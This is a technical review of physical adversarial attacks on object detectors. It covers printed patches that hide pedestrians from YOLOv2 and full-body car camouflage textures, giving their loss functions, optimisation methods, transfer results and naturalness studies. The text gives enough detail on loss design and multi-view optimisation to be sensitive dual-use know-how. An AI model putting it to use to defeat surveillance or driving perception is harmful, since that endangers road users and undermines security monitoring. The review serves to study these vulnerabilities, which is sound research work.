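Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a patch about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of the body. They did not need a 3D model. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the patch in the centre of each box it drew around a person, varying the patch's size, brightness, contrast and rotation at random. They then optimised the patch to lower the highest object probability that YOLOv2 gave to any box. Two further loss terms favoured printable colours and smooth colour transitions.

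In the test photographs, the patch reduced recall from 100% to 26.46%. The starting figure is 100% by definition, because YOLOv2's own detections served as the correct answers. A square of random noise in the same position reduced recall to 87.14%, so covering part of the body accounts for only about 13 points of the 74-point drop.

These figures come from patches pasted into photographs. Thys and colleagues show video footage in which the printed patch often works, but they give no detection rate for it. In the test photographs, the patch failed mostly when it was off-centre, a position the optimisation had not included. They also say that their patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

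Despite these limits, the patch has practical advantages. A person can carry it, put it away and replace it when the detector changes. An attacker with footage from a particular camera can optimise a patch for that scene without labelling the people in it. By comparison, the film on the Peugeot took about a week to print and fit. The journalist Peng (2019) reported that T-shirts with the patch were on sale less than a week after the paper appeared, and quoted David Ha, a Google researcher, who expected them to be useless against systems that did not use a variant of YOLOv2.

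### How FCA covers a car

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, applied their texture to the whole body of a car except the glass, tyres and lights. They started from 12,500 CARLA pictures, each containing a car. For each picture, Kato's renderer draws the camouflaged car from the same camera position, and a separate network finds the outline of the original car. The program then combines the two pictures:

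*I*ₐ = *m* · *O* + (1 − *m*) · *I*

Here *O* is the rendered car, *I* is the CARLA picture, and *m* is 1 inside the car's outline and 0 elsewhere, so the rendered car replaces the original pixel by pixel. DAS, an earlier method that covers only the roof, bonnet and doors, instead adds the rendered pixels to those of the original car. Wang and colleagues say this makes the optimisation less likely to converge.

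The program minimises four terms, using YOLOv3 as the detector:

*L* = 0.05 *L*(overlap) + 1.0 *L*(object) + 0.5 *L*(class) + 1.0 *L*(smooth)

The overlap term measures how well the predicted box matches the true one. The object term is the probability that the box contains an object, and the class term is the box's probability for "car". The smoothness term adds up the squared colour differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckled patterns.

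Removing the smoothness term raised the attack success rate on YOLOv5 only slightly, from 87.67% to 88.59%. An attack succeeded if the detector found the plain car but missed or mislabelled the camouflaged one. The choice between the object and class terms mattered much more. With smoothness kept, the class term alone achieved 82.83% and the object term alone 46.16%. Thys and colleagues found the reverse with their patch. Lowering the object probability reduced recall to 26.46%, but lowering the "person" probability only reduced it to 77.58%. They tested the patch on the detector they had optimised it against, whereas Wang and colleagues measured transfer from YOLOv3 to YOLOv5.

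### How much comes from coverage

FCA did much better than DAS, but it changed the loss and how the car was pasted in, as well as the coverage. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues also made DAS-full, a version of DAS that covers the whole body. They tested the textures in simulation and on a toy car, which they photographed 144 times from eight directions, at three distances and in three settings. The table gives the share of pictures in which the detector found the car. The averages cover YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, SSD and Mask R-CNN.

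| Texture | Coverage | Simulation, average | Toy car, average | Toy car, YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | None | 87.2% | 91.0% | 100% |
| DAS | Roof, bonnet, doors | 68.4% | 71.4% | 100% |
| DAS-full | Whole body | 53.5% | 56.8% | 94.4% |
| FCA | Whole body | 31.4% | 37.0% | 65.3% |

Extending DAS to the whole body (DAS-full) lowered detection by about 15 points in both tests. FCA, which also changes the loss and the pasting, lowered it by another 22 points in simulation and 20 on the toy car. Coverage accounts for roughly two fifths of the difference between DAS and FCA. Wang and colleagues credit their loss for the rest, but they also changed the pasting, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The simulated DAS result comes from the original DAS paper, while DAS-full is Wang and colleagues' own reimplementation, but the similar result on the toy car makes it less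 likely that this difference explains the 15 points.

Coverage alone did very little against YOLOv5, which found the toy car in every photograph with DAS and missed it in only 8 of 144 with DAS-full.

A later comparison in CARLA shows how much the benefit of coverage depends on the height of the camera. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) placed several textures on the same car and tested them from all sides at eight elevation angles. These are some of the AP50 results for YOLOv3, in per cent:

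| Texture | 0° | 5° | 20° | 45° | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 97.6 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| DAS | 93.4 | 95.6 | 98.3 | 73.5 | 86.8 |
| FCA | 93.4 | 73.5 | 70.2 | 10.5 | 52.6 |
| RAUCA | 38.7 | 23.2 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 13.2 |
| The paper's own method | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

FCA did no better than DAS at 0 degrees, with the camera level with the car, but was far stronger from above, where the roof and bonnet fill most of the outline. The result at 0 degrees matters because views in traffic are close to level. A camera 1.5 m above the road and 10 m away looks down at the middle of a car's body, about 0.75 m up, at an angle of only 4 degrees.

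The paper attributes the difference to uncovered parts such as the tyres, which are strong cues when the camera is low and often out of sight when it is high. This can't be the whole explanation, because RAUCA also leaves the tyres uncovered but reaches 38.7 at 0 degrees. The differences among these full-body textures must come largely from the renderer, the loss and the optimisation. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), the later version of *RAUCA*, lists among its improvements more weather conditions, more camera positions and a paint material closer to the printed one.

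Covering every side also makes the optimisation harder. Two views of the same panel can require opposite changes to its colour, and averaging their gradients cancels part of both. The 2025 method starts with the view that has the highest loss, then removes from each later view's gradient the part that repeats or opposes the earlier gradients. Distant cars cover so few pixels that only scattered texture points receive a gradient, so the method copies each gradient to nearby points.

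*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* tested a system that combines six cameras into one map seen from above, and again found that covering the whole car can achieve little. The average precision for the car was 0.618 in plain paint, 0.601 with a patch and 0.593 with FCA, while the paper's own full texture lowered it to 0.191. The comparison favours that texture, because the team optimised it against this system and used the patch and FCA as originally published. But the team also made a full texture with a loss that targeted only the detection scores, and it lowered the average precision only to 0.564, so the choice of loss can remove most of the benefit of a large surface.

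### FCA by view, distance and occlusion

Wang and colleagues also tested FCA against YOLOv5 with 4,320 rendered pictures on a plain background. They varied the direction, the elevation up to 50 degrees, and the distance from 1.5 to 20 renderer units. They did not run DAS or a patch in this test, so it shows how evenly FCA works across viewpoints but not how much covering the whole surface contributes.

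At distances of 1.5 and 3, the attack success rate was at least 93% from every direction. At 10 it ranged from 69% to 92% across directions, and at 20 it was back to 100% from seven of the eight. That recovery may be misleading, because the success rate excludes pictures in which the detector missed the plain car, and there were many of those at long range. For example, one group at a distance of 15 has a rate of 80.85%, which matches 38 successes out of 47. Each group had 90 pictures, so YOLOv5 had probably missed the plain car in the other 43. The rates at 20 may be based on even fewer pictures.

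FCA was also tested on another 1,080 pictures in which the car was partly hidden. At distances of 1.5 and 3, it succeeded in at least 92% of cases, even with 70% or more of the body out of sight. At distances of 5 and 10, the rate was between 62% and 79% and did not fall steadily as more of the car was hidden. At a distance of 10, it was 63% with up to 30% of the body hidden and 79% with at least 70% hidden, perhaps because a detector has little evidence for a mostly hidden car whatever its paint.

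### Hiding something other than the carrier

A patch can also affect objects that it does not touch. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch by Liu et al. that makes a detector miss every object in an image, wherever the patch is placed. The patch reduced YOLO's mean average precision (AP averaged over all classes) from 65.70% to 0.02%. Since pixels outside a box can affect its score, such a patch could in principle hide people or vehicles that have no patch on them, but only while the camera can see the patch.

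The vehicle textures described here aim to hide only the car that carries them. In photographs of the wrapped Audi, the six-camera system missed the Audi but still detected nearby cars, scooters and pedestrians.

### What a full texture leaves unchanged

FCA's formula for combining pictures also shows what paint cannot change. The texture affects only *O*, the pixels inside the car's outline. The outline *m* and everything outside it stay the same, and on a real street that includes the car's shadow on the road. The windows, lights and wheels also keep their normal appearance. A detector that relied mainly on these features would still find the car.

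Paint can mislead a system that estimates a car's geometry from a camera, even though it does not change that geometry. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, attacked networks that use a single picture to estimate the distance to whatever each pixel shows. They note that earlier patches disturbed the estimate only in a small area. Their pattern, repeated over the whole car, changed one network's estimate by 12.75 m on average in simulation, compared with 3.07 m for random colours. The change exceeded 10 m over about half of the car's visible area.

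The best earlier pattern reached 6.88 m, but Zheng and colleagues had spread that one over the whole car too, so coverage does not explain the gap. Full coverage reduces the problem of foreshortening, but their texture still worked less well from angles where little of it was visible or where the panels sloped steeply.

LiDAR, by contrast, measures distance directly rather than inferring it from colours. A car wrapped in printed film still has the shape of a car in the point cloud, so hiding it from LiDAR generally requires changing its shape.

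## What the optimiser minimises, and transfer to other detectors and vehicles

Textures that cover the same car can differ widely in how well they fool detectors, partly because they were optimised with different losses. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) noted that most camouflage research had concentrated on generating the texture and paid less attention to the loss. The choice of loss affects how the car escapes detection and whether the texture still works on detectors it wasn't optimised against.

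### Scores, labels and boxes

*DTA* lowers the highest score of the true class. With *o*(*b*) for the object probability of box *b* and *p*(*b*, *c*) for the probability of class *c*, its loss is

*L*(true class) = −log(1 − max *o*(*b*) · *p*(*b*, car)), with the maximum over all boxes

In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto et al. take the maximum over every class as well, but only for boxes that overlap the true box *b*\* by more than half:

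*L*(all classes) = −log(1 − max *o*(*b*) · *p*(*b*, *c*)), with the maximum over all classes and all boxes with IoU(*b*, *b*\*) > 0.5

An invented example with one box shows the difference:

| Result | Object probability | "Car" | "Truck" | True-class loss | All-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Wrong label | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 1.27 |
| No box | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

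Under the true-class loss, relabelling the car as a truck lowers the loss almost as much as removing the box, so the optimiser produces whichever is easier. The all-class loss doesn't reward relabelling, so it favours removing the box. If the optimiser achieves neither result completely, the detector still draws a box and labels it as a car, but with a lower score.

The loss in *ACTIVE* counts only boxes that overlap the car enough, so the optimiser can also lower it by shifting a box away from the car, however high the box's score remains. Suppose the true box is 200 pixels wide and the detector draws one of the same size 80 pixels to the side. The boxes share 120 pixels of width and together cover 280, so their overlap is 0.43. AP50 requires at least 0.5 and counts this as a miss, although the detector has still reported a car in roughly the right place.

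Some losses are designed to displace the box directly by including a term for the overlap. FCA has such a term, which the survey describes as a way to keep the attack effective when the car fills only a small part of the picture. Wang and colleagues gave this term little weight, so displacing the box is only a minor goal of FCA.

### DAS and the model's attention

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DAS, starts from an attention map instead of lowering a score or moving a box. The map shows how much each part of the picture contributes to the "car" score. To calculate it, the program multiplies each value inside the network by how much the score would rise if that value increased, and keeps only the positive contributions.

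The program then finds the connected regions in which every pixel of the map exceeds a threshold. If there are *K* such regions, the loss is

*L*(attention) = (1/*K*) · Σ *G*ₖ / (*N* − *N*ₖ)

where *G*ₖ is the sum of the map's values in region *k*, *N*ₖ is the number of pixels in that region, and *N* is the number in the whole map. For example, a map of 10,000 pixels with one region of 2,000 pixels and an average value of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2. Halving the values halves the loss. Splitting the region into two equal parts reduces it to 0.089, even though the total amount of attention stays the same.

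This loss penalises strong attention anywhere in the picture. It doesn't include the car's position, so it works only because most of that attention normally falls on the car. It also includes neither the final score nor the box, so it doesn't favour any particular outcome.

The argument for using attention is that different networks rely on similar parts of an object, so a texture that disturbs one network's attention should also disturb another's. The evidence for this is thin, because Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the attention maps of four classifiers on only a single picture of a panda.

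They optimised the texture with 12,500 CARLA pictures and tested it on another 3,000. YOLOv4 supplied the attention maps for the detection experiments. They also printed the texture for a toy car and took 144 photographs. MeshAdv, which they adapted for comparison, used the same source model. The table gives precision in per cent, with a box counted as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half:

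| Test and texture | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, plain | 92.07 | 81.54 | 86.04 | 89.24 |
| Simulation, MeshAdv | 72.45 | 66.44 | 71.84 | 80.84 |
| Simulation, DAS | 72.58 | 65.81 | 62.11 | 70.21 |
| Toy car, plain | 100.00 | 90.28 | 68.06 | 93.75 |
| Toy car, MeshAdv | 100.00 | 61.11 | 56.25 | 63.19 |
| Toy car, DAS | 92.36 | 56.25 | 44.44 | 54.86 |

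In simulation, DAS clearly outperformed MeshAdv against Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, but the two were about equal against the other two detectors. On the toy car, DAS beat MeshAdv against SSD by 7 photographs out of 144. The FCA team found no effect of DAS on YOLOv5 in its own toy-car test.

DAS also has a term that keeps the texture close to a chosen picture, such as a smiling face, so that people find it less odd. Wang and colleagues also tested that picture on the car without the attention loss, which provides a useful control. They used four classifiers and took the attention maps from ResNet-50. ResNet-152's accuracy was 73.51% with the plain car, 47.87% with the picture alone and 32.49% with the full method, so the picture accounted for more than half of the drop. Averaged over the four classifiers, it accounted for only about 7 points of a 26-point drop, because two of them were more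 accurate with the picture than with plain paint. The team reports no such control for detectors.

### ACTIVE and one texture for many cars

A UV map belongs to one 3D model, so a texture for an Audi does not fit a Jeep without a new map. *ACTIVE* avoids this with triplanar mapping, which projects a square pattern onto the car from three directions. For each pixel that shows the car, the program:

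1. calculates the point's 3D position from a depth image, which records the distance to the surface at every pixel;
2. compares neighbouring positions to find which way the surface faces;
3. chooses the closest of the three axes, so that a door counts as facing sideways and a roof as facing upwards;
4. uses the point's other two coordinates to look up a colour in the pattern, which repeats at regular intervals.

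For a roof, the colour at the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) is *T*(*x* mod *w*, *y* mod *w*), where *T* is the pattern, *w* is its width on the car and "mod" gives the remainder after division. If the pattern is 1 m wide, a point 2.3 m along the car and 0.6 m across it gets the colour found 0.3 m along the pattern and 0.6 m across. This method doesn't need a UV map, but every panel has to carry the same repeating pattern, and the pattern can break where a surface turns to face a different axis.

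The pattern has only 64 by 64 points. Suryanto et al. optimised it on five simulated cars at once, with YOLOv3 as the detector. During optimisation they also varied the size, position, brightness and contrast of the rendered pictures. They then tested it on five other cars: a BMW GrandTourer, an Audi A2, a Mercedes C-Class, a Jeep Wrangler and a Tesla Model 3. Each texture appeared in 14,400 pictures. The table gives the AP50 for "car", in per cent:

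| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOv7 | Dynamic R-CNN | Sparse R-CNN | Deformable DETR | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 85.98 | 92.54 | 83.20 | 82.55 | 83.83 | 88.59 |
| Random colours | 66.93 | 85.65 | 69.59 | 70.43 | 47.77 | 78.42 |
| DTA | 32.24 | 59.39 | 45.72 | 43.68 | 19.43 | 56.05 |
| ACTIVE | 22.55 | 41.55 | 30.38 | 42.00 | 14.69 | 51.54 |

The last two detectors are transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture directly, whereas YOLOv3 builds up its result from small neighbouring areas. *ACTIVE* transferred to both transformers, but random colours alone caused just over half of the drop for Deformable DETR. For YOLOv7, random colours caused about 7 points of the 51-point drop, so that result is much better evidence that the optimised pattern transfers.

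Transfer to new cars seems to be easier than transfer to new detectors. *ACTIVE* lowered YOLOv3's AP50 from 90.67 to 19.52 on the Audi E-Tron, one of the cars used in optimisation, and AP50 was only slightly higher on new cars, at 22.55. With *DTA*, AP50 was 33.33 on the E-Tron and 32.24 on the new cars, even though Suryanto et al. had optimised the pattern on the E-Tron alone. A repeating pattern optimised on one car can therefore work on others.

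Most of *ACTIVE*'s advantage did not come from its loss. In a separate test against YOLOv3, the team replaced *DTA*'s loss with the all-class loss and switched triplanar mapping and the random picture changes on or off:

| Loss | Neither addition | Triplanar mapping | Random picture changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA's loss | 60.48 | 48.21 | 48.43 | 24.66 |
| All-class loss | 60.13 | 43.70 | 38.85 | 22.48 |

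With both additions in place, the all-class loss improved the result by only about 2 points, while the additions improved it by more than 35. However, AP50 for "car" doesn't measure the main benefit of an all-class loss. A car labelled "truck" already counts as a miss, so removing its box doesn't change the figure. Measuring that benefit would require counting how many boxes of any class remained on the car.

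### When views pull in different directions

Each of these losses produces one gradient per picture, and the optimiser has to combine these gradients. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* identifies two difficulties, one with distance and one with viewing angle.

A car far from the camera might fill 2,000 pixels. Even if each pixel blends four texture points, the image provides gradients for at most 8,000 of the 262,144 points in a 512 by 512 texture. A close-up reaches many more of the points on the panel it shows. Distant views therefore change scattered points, which may not be the ones the camera picks up from another distance. The paper's gradient calibration copies gradients to nearby points within a set radius, so neighbouring points change together. This helps produce patches of colour large enough to remain visible at a distance.

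For the viewing angle, the corrected version of each gradient *g*ᵢ, with the views sorted from the highest loss to the lowest, is

*g*ᵢ′ = *g*ᵢ − Σ ( *g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ′ / |*g*ⱼ′|² ) *g*ⱼ′, summed over all *j* < *i*

The update is the average of the results. For example, suppose a texture has only two colour values. The harder view has the gradient (2, 0) and the easier one (−1, 1), so the gradients have opposite signs for the first value. Their ordinary average is (0.5, 0.5), and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss in the harder view and leaves the loss in the easier one unchanged. The formula changes the second gradient to (0, 1), which makes the average (1, 0.5). The loss in the harder view now falls twice as fast, but the loss in the easier view rises.

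The method therefore resolves the conflict in favour of the harder view. If the other view then becomes the harder one, their order changes on a later pass. The formula also removes agreement between gradients, so a second gradient identical to the first adds nothing. If a darker panel would work better in seven easy views but a lighter one would work better in the hardest view, the panel becomes lighter. Expectation over transformation instead averages over every view. The method is closer to *R-PGA*, which samples difficult views more often.

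The published version of *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* reports that the two remedies together improve attack success rate over the best earlier methods by an average of 13.46% across distances and 11.03% across angles.

### Optimising against several detectors

Different detectors can also call for opposite changes to the same panel. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, optimise one texture against four detectors at once. To choose them, they compared the gradients of a larger pool of models, using the cosine similarity

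*S* = *g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ / ( |*g*ₐ| |*g*ᵦ| )

This similarity is 1 if the changes needed to fool two detectors are the same and −1 if they are opposite. The program starts with the least similar pair, then repeatedly adds the detector least similar to those already chosen. It selected YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. Two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, were a much weaker pair of sources than dissimilar detectors. Adding a fifth model hardly helped.

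The method, called JMOF, has two main losses. The first is

*L*(detection) = ( log Σ exp(*S*ᵢ) )²

where *S*ᵢ is the score of each box that overlaps the true one by more than 0.3, whatever its label. Like the loss in *ACTIVE*, it favours a missing box over a wrong label. But *ACTIVE* acts on only the highest-scoring box in each picture, while this formula pushes down all the overlapping boxes together. The lower overlap limit also means that a box has to move further before it escapes the loss.

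The second loss acts on features, the grids of numbers that a detector calculates before it draws boxes. It lowers the average value of the features over the car and flattens their peaks, so later stages have less to recognise. Like DAS, it does not push the detector towards a particular wrong answer.

To combine the detectors' gradients, JMOF divides the texture into squares of 16 by 16 points, because two detectors' gradients may point in similar directions on the roof but not on the door. Within each square, it makes the gradients equal in length and perpendicular to one another. Without this step, a gradient ten times longer than the others would determine almost every change. JMOF then adds the gradients, giving more weight to those from detectors that still detect the car.

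Liu and colleagues count a success when the camouflage brings a detector's confidence below 50%. Removing parts of the method gave these success rates in simulation, in per cent:

| Version | Four source detectors | Other convolutional detectors | Other transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.81 | 82.08 | 79.99 |
| Without the detection loss | 40.71 | 41.68 | 46.95 |
| Without the feature loss | 57.91 | 68.75 | 64.93 |
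| Gradients combined over the whole texture | 62.90 | 70.95 | 73.72 |

The detection loss matters most. The feature loss seems to strengthen the attack in general, since removing it weakened the attack by 19 points against the source detectors and by only 13 and 15 against the others. Liu and colleagues argue that the feature loss mainly helps the texture transfer, because a loss based only on final scores fits the source detectors too closely, but these figures don't support that very well.

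They also moved a texture from an SUV to a sports car and a minibus by fitting new UV maps, without further optimisation. They show pictures in which it worked but give no success rate, so the evidence for transfer between vehicles is weaker than in *ACTIVE*.

### Bird's-eye-view maps, segmentation and depth

A multi-camera network builds a bird's-eye view, a map seen from above, by extracting features from each image and arranging them on a grid of the ground around the car carrying the cameras. Later stages use the grid to locate vehicles or mark the area they occupy.

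BEVCA, the method in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, attacks this grid. It renders the camouflaged car from all six cameras, then uses pictures of the same scene without the car. The network turns each set into a grid, *B*(car) and *B*(empty), and the loss is

*L*(grid) = average of | *B*(car) − *B*(empty) | over the part of the grid near the car

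"Near" means within 15 m of the car's distance from the cameras and within 15 degrees of its direction. If the loss reached zero, that part of the grid would look the same as an empty road, and later stages would have nothing to draw a box from. Minimising this loss therefore works towards a missing object more directly than minimising a loss that lowers a score. In practice, some boxes remain but no longer fit the car.

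The team compared this loss with four others, all against a model called BEVFormer-base. It also tested each texture on Lift-Splat-Shoot, a network that marks the area covered by vehicles. The first column gives average precision and the second gives the overlap between the marked and true areas:

| What the loss acts on | BEVFormer-base, detection | Lift-Splat-Shoot, area |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.618 | 0.509 |
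| Final detection scores | 0.564 | 0.450 |
| Features of the separate camera pictures | 0.392 | 0.380 |
| Features in the last detection stage | 0.471 | 0.367 |
| Whole bird's-eye-view grid | 0.612 | 0.498 |
| Part of the grid near the car | 0.191 | 0.253 |

Restricting the loss to part of the grid turned an attack with almost no effect into the strongest one. The paper attributes this to the car taking up only about 3% of the mapped area, so that changes elsewhere outweigh its contribution to the gradient. The restricted loss also worked best against Lift-Splat-Shoot, which was not used in the optimisation.

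Segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, is similar enough to detection that some textures optimised against detectors also work against segmentation networks. The *ACTIVE* texture, optimised only against the detector YOLOv3, reduced the share of car pixels that the segmentation network MaX-DeepLab labelled correctly from 89.77% to 23.46%.

Liu and colleagues found less consistent transfer. They optimised one texture against two detectors and tested it on three segmentation networks. The overlap between the predicted and true car areas fell from 85.14% to 54.66% for MaskFormer but only from 84.41% to 80.44% for SAN. When they replaced one of the source detectors with KNet, another segmentation network, the overlap fell to 27.05% for MaskFormer and 63.20% for SAN. This slightly weakened the attack on detectors. Adding the two gradients without JMOF's adjustment gave worse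 results on both tasks.

Depth estimation is further from detection, because its output is a set of distances, not recognised objects. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues caused large depth errors with a texture optimised for that task, which shows that paint can mislead a depth network but not that camouflage against detectors will do so. Liu and colleagues compared textures optimised with and without a depth network. A texture optimised against two detectors caused a depth error of 7.92, measured as the change from the plain car. Optimising against one detector and the depth network DPT raised the error to 56.68, while the detector's average precision was 46.13%, compared with 41.49% for the texture without DPT. One texture can therefore attack both tasks, but most of the effect on depth appeared only when the optimisation included a depth network.

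### How unfamiliar the targets were

A black-box target can still closely resemble the source model, which makes successful transfer less surprising. DAS tested transfer from YOLOv4 to YOLOv5 and from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, although its other targets had different designs. Four of BEVCA's simulated detection targets were variants of BEVFormer, the model it attacked directly. Even so, the score of one variant, BEVFormer-tiny, fell only from 0.514 to 0.381, compared with 0.404 for an older texture called CNCA.

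The segmentation networks are a better test of BEVCA because they have different architectures. As well as reducing the overlap for Lift-Splat-Shoot, BEVCA reduced it from 0.609 to 0.307 for Cross View Transformer and from 0.570 to 0.273 for SinBEVT. On the full-size Audi, it also worked against BEVDet, a detector that builds the map differently.

JMOF's targets were not fully black-box, because Liu and colleagues chose the four source models from a pool that included the targets, using the gradients of every model in it. An attacker without access to a target could not have included it in this comparison. One target, Swin-S, is also a larger version of the source Swin-T and uses the same detection stage. The selection may also explain why the success rate was higher against the targets than against the sources, since the program picked as sources the models that had least in common.

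Training on the same pictures can make networks alike even when their designs differ. The detectors in the *ACTIVE* and DAS tests were all trained on COCO, a large public set of labelled photographs. The models in the BEVCA tests were trained on nuScenes, a set of driving scenes, and then all trained further on the same 500 simulated samples. Without that extra training, BEVCA still lowered BEVFormer-base's score from 0.309 to 0.080, but the low starting score shows that the original model handled CARLA's pictures poorly.

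*ACTIVE* includes one of the few tests of transfer to a model trained on different data. Suryanto et al. also ran a version of MaX-DeepLab trained on Cityscapes, a separate set of street scenes. Its accuracy on car pixels fell from 90.70% to 17.45%, an even larger drop than for the COCO version. In this case at least, the attack did not need the source and target models to share training images.

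Comparisons between methods can also mislead, because a texture can become much less effective when another team renders it differently. Suryanto et al. tested the published FCA texture on the Audi E-Tron against YOLOv3. The car's AP50 was 52.05% with FCA's original renderer but 92.28% when Unreal Engine, the game engine behind CARLA, drew the whole car, because reflections hid most of the pattern. For *ACTIVE* the same change raised AP50 from 1.28% to only 7.29%. This shows which finished texture works better under realistic lighting, but it is a poor test of FCA's loss because the FCA texture wasn't optimised under that lighting.

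BEVCA's main comparison has a similar weakness because it also reused published textures. Its comparison of five losses, which kept the renderer, car and target model the same, is more informative. Liu and colleagues reran the optimisation for several older methods with their own renderer. All of them improved, which confirms that the renderer had affected earlier comparisons, but JMOF still had the highest success rate.

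## Patterns that people do not find suspicious

Most of these losses depend only on a detector's output, so the textures rarely look like anything a person would put on a car. In *CNCA*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked 45 people to rate pictures of cars from 1 (not natural at all) to 5 (very natural). The plain car averaged 4.68, while cars with DAS, FCA, DTA and ACTIVE textures averaged between 1.84 and 2.11. A person who notices such a pattern can report or remove it, even if every detector misses the car.

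Many papers claim that their patterns look natural, but few test this on people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found such claims in 20 of the papers. Eleven of the 20 had no experiment to support the claim, and only five had tested it with human viewers.

### Three meanings of "stealthy"

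"Stealthy" can mean that a pattern looks natural, that a vehicle blends into its background, or that a change is too small to notice. These properties can conflict. Graffiti can look natural on a car because people paint cars that way, but it stands out in most streets. A car painted in forest colours blends in among trees but looks strange in a car park.

Changes too small to notice rarely work once the object is photographed, and they can be weak against detectors even when the attacker edits the image directly. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, tested DiffAttack, which makes only subtle changes. It lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 85.6% to 77.7% on ordinary photographs of vehicles and from 98.3% to 98.0% on aerial ones. DiffAttack was built for classifiers, so a method built for detectors might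 do better.

Each meaning also calls for a different test. Viewers can rate how natural a car looks, but to test whether it blends in, researchers would have to ask them to find it in a scene. To test whether a change is invisible, they would have to ask viewers to tell the altered car from the original. The studies of the methods described here used ratings or preferences, so they don't show how quickly a person would notice the car.

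### Staying close to a chosen picture

UPC is an early method that Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, designed for both people and cars. It starts from an ordinary picture, such as a photograph of an animal, and limits how far the pattern can move away from it. After each update, the program applies

*T* ← min( max( *T*, *I* − *ε* ), *I* + *ε* )

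to every colour value, where *T* is the pattern, *I* is the chosen picture and *ε* is the largest change allowed. If a pixel in the picture has a red value of 120 and *ε* is 30, the red value in the pattern has to stay between 90 and 150. UPC also has a smoothness penalty, like FCA.

Attacks on digital images use the same formula, but *I* is the original image, so that the changes stay invisible. In UPC, *I* is the picture chosen for the pattern, so the result resembles that picture instead of the car's ordinary paint. Huang and colleagues expected people to take the pattern for decoration.

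"Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors" tested its method, UPC, on simulated people with patterns on eight areas of their clothing and accessories. Faster R-CNN correctly labelled a standing person in 98% of images without a pattern, 96% with unaltered natural pictures in those areas, and 7% with UPC patterns. With UPC patterns, it correctly labelled a sitting person, whose body covered some of the patterns, in 46% of images.

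Huang and colleagues also put patterns on a real Volvo XC60 and a Volkswagen Tiguan, leaving the windows, lights and tyres uncovered. They took 120 photographs from 8 to 12 m away, at angles up to 45 degrees to either side. The detector found the plain cars every time but labelled the camouflaged ones "car" in only 29 photographs. In their example pictures it drew a box and labelled the car "bird", so the attack's 91 successes include wrong labels as well as missing boxes. Their main comparisons don't include a version without the limit *ε*, so it is unclear how much staying close to the picture weakens the attack.

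Li, Zhang and colleagues later tested how natural UPC looks. They made 2,688 CARLA images of plain cars, cars with harmless paintwork and cars with one of five attacks, including UPC and DAS. The 126 participants, recruited on a university campus, looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Plain cars averaged 3.93, while the best-rated attack, MeshAdv, scored 2.77, so UPC scored lower than that.

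The choice of picture made only a small difference. Replacing UPC's bird with a cat, the most natural-looking of the ten pictures tested, raised UPC's rating by 8%, or about 0.2 points. Viewing conditions could change ratings by up to 35%, and cars looked more natural from further away and in brighter light. The size of the effect varied between attacks. UPC looked more natural overall than AdvCam, a method that gives its pattern the style of a chosen picture, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 m. A study that shows each car from only one distance can therefore rank the methods incorrectly.

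The researchers also tracked the participants' eyes. Attacks received lower ratings when people looked more at the vehicle and less at its surroundings. DAS is meant to avoid human attention, but the eye-tracking data showed no clear difference between it and the other attacks.

### Matching the background

FPA, from Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, can add a penalty that makes the car's colours more like those of its surroundings. The program first calculates the background's average colour *c* and chooses a tolerance *w*. The penalty is

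*L*(concealment) = average over the texture of (*T* − (*c* − *w*))² + (*T* − (*c* + *w*))²

This penalty is meant to keep the colours within a range around the average. But the expression inside the average simplifies to 2(*T* − *c*)² + 2*w*², and 2*w*² doesn't depend on the texture, so the tolerance *w* has no effect on the optimisation. The penalty pulls every point towards the same average colour, which suits a desert better than a street with many colours.

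FPA also has a smoothness penalty and a printability penalty. The printability penalty adds up the distance from each colour in the texture to the nearest colour that a printer can produce. For example, it pushes an unprintable bright green towards the closest printable green.

The team optimised textures for three kinds of scene and tested them against YOLOv5. An attack succeeded if the detector gave no box a score of at least 0.5. These are the success rates in per cent:

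| Texture | Desert | Grass | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Without the concealment penalty | 91.08 | 92.59 | 87.86 |
| With the concealment penalty | 83.56 | 87.27 | 84.89 |

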